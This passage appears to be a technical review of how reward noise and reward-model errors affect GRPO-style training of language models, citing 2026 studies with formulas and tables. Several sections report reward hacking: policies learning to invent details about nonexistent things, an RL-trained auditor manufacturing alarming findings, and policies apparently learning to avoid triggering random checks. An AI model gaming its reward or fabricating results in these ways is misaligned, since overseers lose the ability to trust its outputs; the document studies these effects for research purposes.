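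Division also magnifies small idiosyncratic errors when answers are about equally good. Suppose four answers should all score 5 but get 5.00, 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99. Their advantages are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41, as large as if the answers differed greatly. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in the update that is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10.

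### Four kinds of noise on coding tasks

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how errors are distributed within a group of answers to the same problem. They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, using groups of 16 answers. Each problem has three unit tests, and an answer's reward is the fraction it passes. They flipped some test results from pass to fail or fail to pass, then measured the trained models on 90 other problems with correct test results.

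The experiment had four versions. In each, any given test result had a 10% chance of being flipped, but the versions differed in which results flipped together. In the first, each result for each answer flipped independently. In the second, all three results for an answer flipped together. In the third, a test's results for all 16 answers flipped together. In the fourth, every result for the whole group flipped together.

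The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Results that flip together | Runs | Best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4 | 0.900 ± 0.010 | 0.884 ± 0.013 |
| All results for the whole group | 6 | 0.891 ± 0.015 | 0.883 ± 0.019 |
| One test, for the whole group | 2 | 0.893 ± 0.003 | 0.881 ± 0.007 |
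| All tests, for one answer | 2 | 0.864 ± 0.011 | 0.863 ± 0.012 |
| Each result separately | 2 | 0.854 ± 0.013 | 0.852 ± 0.014 |

Noise that affected the whole group lowered scores by less than one point out of 100, while noise that affected answers separately lowered them by about four. The pattern was similar for GLM4 9B, whose best reward was 0.905 without noise, 0.900 and 0.891 with group-level noise, and 0.866 and 0.875 with noise in separate answers. Three of the four noisy GLM4 settings had only one run.

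These differences are small compared with their uncertainty. For Qwen3 8B with whole-group flips, the 95% interval for the change in best reward runs from −2.6 to +1.4 points. A similar interval for flipping all of one answer's tests, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is wider, at roughly −8 to +1 points, because there were only two runs. Neither interval includes uncertainty from the choice of 90 test problems. The agreement between results for two models is some evidence of a difference between noise structures, but its exact size remains uncertain.

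The researchers also varied the rate of whole-group flips. The average reward over two fixed evaluations late in training was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 20% noise, 0.870 with 30%, 0.806 with 40% and 0.355 with 50%. The interval for the change from no noise to 20% noise is −2.9 to +1.8 points. At 50%, results varied greatly between runs.

In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, the best scores were 0.600 without noise, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30% noise, compared with 0.540 before training. The test had one run per setting and used a different training algorithm.

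### Why a flipped group is not a shared error

Flipping a group's test results reverses the order of its rewards. A reward of r becomes 1 − r, so answers with rewards of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 end up with 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A shared error would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged, so these results do not show that shared error is harmless in training.

Answer i's error is 1 − 2r_i, which can be split in the usual way into shared and idiosyncratic errors. The shared error b is the group's mean error, 1 − 2r̄, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. The idiosyncratic error is the remainder, e_i = −2(r_i − r̄), and is largest for the worst answers. Best-of-n would choose the worst answer from such a group.

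Training can still work because it averages over many groups. A flip reverses every advantage, so the advantages stay at A with probability 1 − p and become −A with probability p. The expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With 10% noise, the average update to the policy points in the same direction as without noise but is 80% as large, and with 50% noise it is zero. The formula does not hold exactly in the experiment. First, answers without a proper code block got a fixed penalty of −0.25, which the noise never flipped, so the models could still learn something at 50% noise. Second, GRPO limits how far one batch can move the policy, and past that limit positive and negative advantages no longer have equal and opposite effects.

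All four kinds of noise change an answer's average score from r to p + (1 − 2p)r. If the algorithm only subtracted the group mean, the average update would be (1 − 2p) times the correct one in every case. The four kinds must therefore differ in how much individual updates vary and in how the noise interacts with division by the standard deviation.

As the policy improves, groups in which every answer is correct become common. Flipping the results for such a group together makes all the answers look wrong, so there is still no update. But if each answer's results flip separately with a probability of 10%, at least one of the 16 answers looks wrong 81% of the time. If exactly one does, its advantage is nearly −4, and training pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

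Flipping one test for the whole group sometimes produces a true shared error. If all 16 answers pass the test, the flip lowers each score by a third of a point, and this equal change cancels out. If only some pass, the flip reverses which answers score higher on that test. Plesner and colleagues present the algebra as a reason to study the structure of noise, but they did not separately check whether it explains the gap between group-level and answer-level noise.

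They also ran a version in which two separate random choices decided whether a group's passes became fails and whether its fails became passes. If each change happens 10% of the time, the group keeps its advantages 81% of the time, reverses them 1% of the time, and loses them the remaining 18%, because all its rewards become identical. The average is again 80% of the correct advantage, but the variance is half as large, so the error rate alone doesn't determine how noisy training will be.

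### When sharing one random result reverses training

A random error shared by several answers can reverse the average update, whereas whole-group flips leave it pointing in the right direction. Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, studies AI agents that call a tool whose results vary at random. To save money, a system may run the tool once and give every answer in the group the same result.

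In Gupta's main example, the policy chooses each of two actions half the time. The safe action always earns a reward of 0.9. The other action calls the tool and earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Training should therefore make the safe action more common.

Suppose every tool call in a group gets the same result. With probability 0.8, the tool action scores 0.1 higher than the safe one, and with probability 0.2 it scores 0.9 lower. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1, so the safe action is better on average. But the group contains only two different rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.1 as large as a gap of 0.9. Only which action scored higher then matters, and since that is the tool action 80% of the time, training makes the worse action more common.

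The table gives the expected update for different group sizes. Positive values make the tool action more common, which is the wrong direction.

| Group size | Divided, separate tool results | Divided, one shared result | Mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −0.013 |
| 8 | 0.112 | 0.278 | −0.022 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | 0.298 | −0.025 |

The division causes the reversal, since subtracting the mean without dividing gives the right direction at every group size. Larger groups eventually correct the reversal if each answer has its own tool result, but not if all the answers share one, because even 64 answers then contain only one random draw from the tool.

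The shared luck would cancel if it changed every answer's reward by the same amount, but it affects only the answers that called the tool. A lucky result raises their rewards by 0.2 over the average for that action and leaves the safe answers' rewards unchanged. The error therefore differs between candidates and is idiosyncratic, like an error shared by five of 16 answers that contain the same wrong step. In Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flips, the correct and reversed gaps are the same size, so discarding the size doesn't change which direction wins on average. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, so discarding their sizes changes the result.

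Gupta calculated updates for 540 combinations of settings. With division, the expected update pointed the wrong way in 108 of them when tool results were shared and in 54 when they were separate. It never pointed the wrong way when the algorithm only subtracted the mean. These counts depend on the chosen settings and don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Gupta trained no language model, but confirmed that an existing cache, TVCache, can share results this way. In one test with a tool whose results vary, all 16 calls received the first result. TVCache is designed for tools that always return the same result in the same state, so this test was outside its intended use.

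### How independent noise weakens learning

When each answer gets its own random error, the main danger is that a good answer will appear worse than average. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens when the errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ_e². Subtracting the group mean reduces the error variance to σ_e²(1 − 1/G). For an answer whose quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean, the probability that its advantage has the correct sign is

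Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where SNR is the variance of quality within the group divided by σ_e², and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In a group of eight with a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, the advantage has the right sign 70% of the time. If three of the four units of error variance are shared, they cancel, and this rises to 86%. The same split raised the best-of-16 gain from 0.79 to 1.25. Both percentages are somewhat too high for a typical answer, because most answers are closer to the group's mean and their signs are easier to reverse.

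For rewards of 0 or 1, the corresponding errors are false positives and false negatives. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that a wrong answer is marked right with probability ρ⁺ and a right answer is marked wrong with probability ρ⁻, independently for each answer. The average reward for a right answer is then 1 − ρ⁻, and for a wrong one it is ρ⁺. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to

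1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives make the average update 70% as strong as it would be without noise. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the figure can differ, because noise changes the standard deviation too. In large groups, the update is still about 70% as strong for a problem that the policy solves half the time, but only 45% as strong for one it solves 5% of the time.

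Weakening the reward signal without changing its direction might slow training, and with a KL penalty it also changes where training ends, because the penalty stays the same. In the formula for the optimal policy, multiplying the reward by 0.7 has the same effect as making the penalty about 1.4 times as strong. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise similarly lowers the success rate at which GRPO training settles, although the policy still does better than it did at the start. Plesner and colleagues used no KL penalty, which may be one reason their models tolerated noise so well.

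### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula corrects the average reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

If 10% of wrong answers are marked right and 20% of right answers are marked wrong, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to about 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 to about −0.14. The corrected reward then averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

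This correction has no effect in standard GRPO. Subtracting ρ⁺ shifts every reward equally, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the group mean. Dividing every reward by the same number cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction makes every advantage about 1.4 times as large in this example. A weaker KL penalty would change the objective in the same way.

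The table shows their results for Dr. GRPO with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. MATH, like GSM8K, is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model and test | No noise | Noise | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
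| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The correction helped in every row, but the loss from noise ranged from under two points to nearly 13, so losses are not always as small as they were on MBPP. In the second row, the corrected model unexpectedly did better than the model trained without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularization, but the difference could come from ordinary variation between runs.

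Another result suggests that this variation is considerable. The researchers trained Qwen3 0.6B using a real reward model, converting its scores to 0 or 1. Standard GRPO reached 76.5% on GSM8K, and GRPO with only the reward formula reached 72.8%, although by their algebra the two methods should produce the same advantages. The full correction reached 79.1%, which is 2.6 points above standard GRPO but less than the unexplained 3.7-point gap between the first two methods.

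With real reward models and Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems. Converting scores to 0 or 1 with a fixed cut-off can also reintroduce shared error into training, because a shared shift creates a difference between answers if it moves only some of them across the cut-off.

### Errors in real groups

The correction assumes that errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined a small Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems, in 24,998 groups of eight. The correlation between the checker's errors on two answers in the same group was 0.53. By the formula for an effective number of judges, the eight errors carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots.

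This correlation isn't necessarily bad for training, although Xin presents it as a problem for the idea that averaging over a group reduces error. If an error adds the same amount to every score in a group, a correlation of 1 is ideal, because subtracting the group mean removes the error completely. The measured correlation also includes differences in error rate between prompts, which arise even if errors on the same prompt are independent.

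When rewards are 0 or 1, the same checker mistake can affect answers unequally. Suppose a checker rejects every answer written with a square root, in a group where some of those answers are right. The right answers' rewards drop from 1 to 0, while the wrong answers' rewards stay at 0. Right and wrong answers now have the same reward, so the group produces no update to the policy. About 65% of Xin's groups had identical rewards, though many of these groups probably came from very easy or very hard problems.

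### Noise that changes at every visit

Plesner and colleagues redrew which results to flip each time a problem came up, which was about 33 times per problem over 260 training steps. With 10% noise, the whole group of results for a problem would be flipped about three of those times and correct the other 30, so the correct results would almost always outweigh the flipped ones. If the results were instead flipped every time for the same 10% of problems, training would always push the policy the wrong way on those problems. The average of (1 − 2p)A would still hold over the whole set of problems, but not for any one of them.

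A fixed reward model behaves more like the second case, because it makes the same mistake each time it scores the same text. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 travel plans for groups of travellers, each rewritten in 55 ways that kept the content the same. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical text the same score, so a test that only repeated the question would have found no noise. Yet changing the order in which one plan discussed its travellers moved its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Within a group of answers, this error is idiosyncratic, and training can teach a policy to exploit it.

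Other papers also distinguish random errors from persistent ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect checkers, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while false positives that the policy can exploit lead to a plateau or collapse. It adds that random errors also lower the final result when training has a KL penalty and a fixed budget. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) separates systematic errors from random flips, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats wrong reference answers as a separate, persistent problem.

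Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best reward of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The reward fell even though the smaller judge accepted more than 90% of the correct results. Each judge was used in only one run, and the smaller judge also made more errors overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate persistence as the cause.

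## Errors that reinforcement learning learns to repeat

A policy rarely writes the same long answer twice, but many of its answers share features such as bullet lists, extra length or a confident tone. If a reward model overrates lists, training can teach the policy to write them for every kind of prompt. The policy learns much less from a mistake about one particular answer. Best-of-n sampling can exploit both kinds of mistake, so the difference between them matters mainly in training.

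### A reward model that overrates lists

Suppose a reward model's error on an answer is

total error = w · f(x,a) + r(x,a)

Here f is 1 if the answer contains a bullet list and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the amount by which the reward model overrates lists. The residual r is a one-off error, unrelated to lists or to anything else that answers have in common, and it averages zero for each prompt. If a fraction p of the policy's answers contain lists, the total splits into

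b(x) = w · p

e(x,a) = w · (f(x,a) − p) + r(x,a)

The first term of e, the recurring error, can contribute little to the idiosyncratic variance. If w is 0.7, p is 10% and the residuals have a variance of 1, the recurring error has a variance of only 0.044, so 96% of that variance comes from the one-off residuals. In best-of-16 with a quality variance of 1, the residuals alone cut the gain from 1.77 to about 1.25 under the normal model.

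For training, suppose that a single weight θ sets the log-odds of a list on every prompt, and that lists make answers worse by 0.2. A list then raises an answer's score by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 on average. With a learning rate of 1, no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation, the average policy-gradient update is

change in θ = average of s · (f − p) = 0.5 · p(1 − p)

The table follows the policy from a starting point of 10% lists. The errors leave out the residuals.

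| Answers with lists | Updates so far | Next change in θ | Shared error b | Error e of a list answer | Quality lost to lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 27 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 53 | 0.045 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 242 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 100% | Never quite reached | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |

The residuals also move θ, because by chance they raise the scores of answers with lists in some batches and lower them equally often in others. With 512 answers per update, these random shifts typically add up to about 0.09 over the first 27 updates, while the recurring error and the small quality difference move θ by 2.2. The steady shift grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the random one grows more slowly. The recurring error therefore makes the policy write lists habitually even though it is only 4% of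 the error variance, and the rest of the variance has almost no effect on how often the policy writes them.

The same contrast holds for rare errors. Suppose the reward model scores one particular answer to one prompt above everything else, and the policy writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-n with 1,000 candidates picks it 9.5% of the time. If training visits the prompt 33 times with groups of eight, the policy has only a 2.6% chance of ever writing the answer. If the reward model instead overrates a phrase that appears in one answer in 1,000 on every prompt, a batch of 512 answers has a 40% chance of containing it, so training will soon find the phrase and can make it more common on every prompt.

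### When every answer has the feature

In the last rows of the table, the reward model still overrates lists by 0.7, but the error has moved from e to b because almost all the candidates now have lists. When 99% of candidates have lists, about 92% of groups of eight contain only lists. In those groups, the error cancels like any other shared error and no longer affects updates, but quality stays 0.2 lower.

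The damage is also hard to undo. Best-of-n can't pick an answer without a list if every candidate has one. If the developer switches to a perfectly accurate reward model when 99% of answers have lists, a list then lowers the score by 0.2, but the policy learns this only from the few groups that contain both kinds of answer. In the model, it takes about 540 updates to reduce the share of answers with lists from 99% to 50%, compared with about 215 to raise it from 50% to 99%.

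A KL penalty would stop the rise earlier. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the optimal policy writes lists 94% of the time, because beyond that rate the penalty would grow faster than the reward.

These numbers are derived from an assumed model, not measured. The model's most important assumption is that learning to write lists on one prompt makes them more likely on others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a version of this for a simple policy in which each answer a has a vector of features φ(a). Under continuous training on exact averages, an answer's logit, which sets its probability relative to other answers, changes at the rate

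π(a)A(a)‖φ(a)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(a)⟩

where A is an answer's score minus the policy's average score, and the sum covers every other answer z. The first term is the answer's effect on itself. The second is spillover from other answers, which is large when their features are similar. If many overrated answers have lists, their contributions add up and also raise the probability of list answers that the reward model never overrated. Shang and colleagues prove this for a single prompt, so applying it across prompts is an inference.

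### Measuring how a habit spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how much a trait of a policy's answers changes in one update. Let ω be an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For any trait that can be read from the text, such as whether it contains a list,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, trait)

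This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. It holds because the new average equals the old average of ω times the trait, and ω averages 1.

The formula also shows why only differences within a prompt matter. Training changes the probabilities of answers but not the mix of prompts, so ω averages 1 within each prompt, and differences in the trait between prompts drop out. Soubki and colleagues point out that a trait can't change if no answer has it. The formula also gives zero change when every answer has it, because a constant has no covariance with anything. This second case, shown in the last row of the table, is again an inference.

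The first check of the formula was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on quality, but some answers had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. An unwanted habit can therefore become more common even when the reward has no errors, if the habit tends to accompany good answers during training.

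Soubki and colleagues then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and ran each setting three times for 100 updates. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 other questions with wrong suggestions and checked how much changing the suggestion changed the answer. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. This is good evidence for the accounting, but the accounting takes the change in probabilities as given and doesn't predict which features a reward model will overrate.

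Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that tests on several reinforcement learning pipelines supported it. In principle, it could show how much of a trait's increase comes from a reward model's error and how much comes from real quality.

The variety of training prompts also affects what a policy learns. Training reinforces a habit that earns reward on every prompt more often than a trick that works on only one. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes a policy more likely to develop reasoning about how to obtain reward, since that reasoning is useful across tasks. As with lists, this depends on what the policy learns on one task carrying over to others.

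Changing the prompts can also stop training from rewarding a bad habit. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Asking the judge to compare two investigations of the same target was more robust. But the auditor still raised too many false alarms unless some targets were harmless, because raising an alarm is always right when every target has a hidden bad behaviour. When half the targets in each batch were harmless, it scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding false alarms.

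Shared error has no average effect on a policy-gradient update, so the comparisons can't have improved the average update by removing it. They must have helped by changing the judge's errors about one investigation relative to another, or by making the updates less noisy.

### What different reward models taught

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measure recurring error in training in the most detail. They borrow the term *rent* from economics for the part of a reward that true quality doesn't justify. They put all scores on a common scale and define an answer's rent as its score from the trained reward model minus its score from a gold reward. The gold reward is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. If it counts as true quality, rent is the total error, b + e.

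Because e averages zero over the policy's own answers at every stage of training, any rise in average rent is a rise in b. The list model behaves the same way. Differences between candidates drive the updates, which produce a policy whose answers the reward model overrates as a group.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model in separate runs. Both reward models learned from the same pool of preference data and were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and a light KL penalty. The researchers ran each combination of policy and reward model with three seeds.

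Scores kept rising while gold reward levelled off. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, gold reward peaked at step 370 and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below that peak, so this was the milder kind of overoptimization, in which quality stops improving. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In the same run, rent made up 7% of the gain in score by step 50 and 39% by step 600.

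To see which habits the policies had learned, the researchers asked them factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up studies, laws and novels.

| Policy | Reward model | Share of score gain that was rent | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 21% | 95% |
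| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The habits depended more on the reward model than on the policy. The Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on answers from the two untrained policies. Policies trained against it almost always made things up. Policies trained against the Llama reward model often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Such questions are rare in the training prompts, so the policies had applied habits learned on other kinds of prompts, which a mistake about particular training answers is unlikely to cause.

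Sycophancy didn't grow in any of the four combinations, despite large idiosyncratic errors in the reward models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both reward models gave about the same score to policies' answers whether or not they followed the suggestion, but the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for the answers that followed it. Updates depend on differences in score, which combine quality and error. In the list model, this is the case where w equals the loss in quality. The error cancels the loss, so the habit neither grows nor shrinks, although an accurate reward model would have reduced it.

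Wang and colleagues also found an error that behaves like shared error. Reward models gave about 0.1 standard deviations more rent to answers from a policy in their own family than reward models from other families did. The extra rent was present in single, unselected answers, and it hardly changed when best-of-n used up to 256 candidates. Neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning extracted more rent from a related reward model than from an unrelated one. Adding the same bonus to all of a policy's answers would produce this pattern, because it wouldn't favour any of those answers over the others.

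### Formatting in training and in best-of-n

To measure the rent from particular habits, Wang and colleagues wrote eight automatic rules that each remove one feature, such as formatting, disclaimers or lists of resources, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. They then rescored the edited answers. For the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent at the end of training. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of resources for about 5%.

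In the same Qwen pair, formatting's share had been −20% at step 100, so early in training the reward model undervalued formatted text relative to the gold reward. Best-of-n from the untrained policy showed no rent from formatting, and no combination of the eight rules explained much of its rent. These results fit the idea that best-of-n mostly finds scattered mistakes, while training builds up recurring ones.

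This comparison calls for caution because it doesn't match the two methods for how far they move from the starting policy, and best-of-n with 256 candidates moves at most about 4.5 nats. Best-of-n can also select only formatting that the starting policy already writes. The change from −20% to 35% suggests that training changed the style of formatting, or where it appeared, in ways the reward model overrated. The weight w would then change during training, whereas the list model keeps it fixed.

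Much of the rent also remains unexplained. Together, the rules accounted for 6% to 30% of the rent that training added, and longer answers accounted for 14% to 30%, with some overlap between the two. Some of the rest is probably the invented details and deflection that the questions revealed, and some could be one-off errors or habits that nobody has named.

Formatting increased similarly in larger public models. In three model series of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the share of answers with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in a final stage that used exact checks. That stage may not have rewarded formatting, or formatting may already have been so common that answers hardly differed in whether they used it.

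A random check is likely to find a recurring error, which helps the developer. Wang and colleagues replaced the scores of some randomly chosen training answers with the gold score, minus a penalty if the rent was large. With the average penalty held constant, raising the share of answers checked from 2% to 20% increased the trained policy's win rate with an independent judge by about 4 points. Rare checks with severe penalties were barely better than no checks. Per check, random checks worked as well as checks aimed at suspicious answers. When the rule for choosing suspicious answers did not change, slightly more answers than expected fell just below its threshold, an early sign that policies may learn to avoid triggering the rule.

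### When correcting one bias creates another

If a reward model overrates long answers, a developer can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can replace one bad habit with another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using the reward

score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

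where a token is a word or part of a word. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds for each.

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

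Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to a correlated feature. Part of the mechanism may be simpler, since expressing doubt takes words. At λ = 4, a ten-token phrase of doubt lowers the reward by 0.4 points, so the penalty favors leaving such phrases out even if the reward model has no preference about them. Fein and colleagues' earlier tests suggest that some reward models also prefer confident answers, in which case the two effects would add up. The comparison of penalties doesn't separate the two effects.

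The formal part of the paper resembles the list model with several features. It splits a reward model's score on a fixed set of answers into

score = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder

where each φ is a feature, such as length or confidence, and each g is the weight that best fits the scores. This differs from the list model in two ways. It splits the whole score, which includes true quality, and its remainder is only uncorrelated with the chosen features, so it can contain recurring errors tied to features that nobody included.

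The weights also depend on which answers the researcher collects. A correction that brings the weight on length to zero for the test answers may leave it above or below zero for the answers the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes quality worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They surveyed 30 published papers on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward model and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

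Shared error can distort these weights too. If difficult prompts get long answers, and the reward model gives every answer to a difficult prompt a low score, length will seem to lower scores even if it makes no difference between two answers to the same prompt. The shared error b(x) changes the measured weight even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Lamparth and colleagues give a version of the weights that avoids this problem.

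### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, depending on their effect on training. High scores for bad answers are harmful because they can lead the policy to those answers or slow its progress towards good ones. An error is usually benign if the answer's score is below the policy's starting average, since training generally makes such an answer less likely no matter how far too low its score is. The exception is an excellent answer that mistakenly gets a low score.

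Errors on improbable answers are also benign. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on answers with a small enough total probability at the start of training, training on either gives nearly the same policy. The theorem guarantees little in practice, because the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the reward errors are at most 1, and training lasts one unit of time, the mis-scored answers must have a total probability below about one in a million to keep the two policies within 1% of each other.

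A beneficial error can occur when the policy is much more likely to write mediocre answers than excellent ones. Suppose the policy chooses among three answers with unrelated features. It gives a mediocre answer with a quality of 0.5 half the time, an excellent answer with a quality of 1 in 1% of cases, and a worthless answer with a quality of 0 otherwise, so the average quality is 0.26. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12, while the excellent answer's grows at 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074. The policy therefore comes to favor the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that such a policy can stay stuck for an arbitrarily long time.

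If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the average score is 0.01. The excellent answer's logit rises at about 0.01 and the others' fall. Quality improves more slowly at first, but the policy doesn't get stuck at a quality of 0.5. The same error would hurt best-of-n, because a set of 16 candidates contains no excellent answer 85% of the time, and the reward model would then give mediocre and worthless answers the same score.

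Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify the usual accuracy measure, weighting each mistake by how much harm it should do in training. The new measures usually predicted the performance of trained policies better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were sometimes still weak. Shang and colleagues also found that giving partial credit for partly correct answers can slow learning if the policy writes them much more often than fully correct ones.

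Nearly equal scores can make a reward model a slow teacher even if its ranking is perfect, and Razin and colleagues put a bound on the delay. The time needed to raise quality by a given amount is at least of the order of

(average variance of scores within a prompt)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance of a reward model's scores within a prompt by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum training time by a factor of ten. The paper also constructs a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves quality much faster than one with a perfect ranking, because its scores vary more. Shared error can't speed up training this way because it adds nothing to the variance within a prompt.

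The same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's responses and similar scores to another's. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that an imperfect reward model could train a policy better than the true reward did, if its scores varied more. When a reward model repeatedly overrates some feature, that error also increases the variance as long as only some of the candidate responses have the feature. The policy then learns faster, but part of what it learns is wrong. Once all the candidates have the feature, the error no longer adds variance.

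### Whether one-off errors matter in training

One-off errors are probably not harmless in training. The clearest evidence is Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, in which redrawn errors in separate answers appeared to lower the trained models' rewards. Redrawn errors and one-off errors have the same effect on a policy that never repeats an answer, so a real reward model's one-off errors should also slow learning.

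One-off errors can also create habits by chance if batches are small. In the list model with eight answers per update instead of 512, the residuals typically shift θ by about 0.7 over the first 27 updates, a third of the shift that the recurring error and the small quality difference cause together. The policy might then start using lists often, or stop using them, because of chance errors in a few scores.

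A one-off error can also become persistent. If answers are short, or training reuses the same prompts many times, the policy may write the same overrated answer repeatedly. Each repetition makes the answer more likely, until the policy has memorised it. Most of the damage would be on the training prompts, so tests on new prompts would miss much of it.

The most basic objection is that an error may seem "one-off" only because nobody has found the feature behind it. A neural network can learn patterns that have no simple name, so an error that looks random to a researcher may recur in a way the policy can detect. The unexplained rent in Wang and colleagues' experiment could be of this kind. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every error outside a list of known features is harmless.

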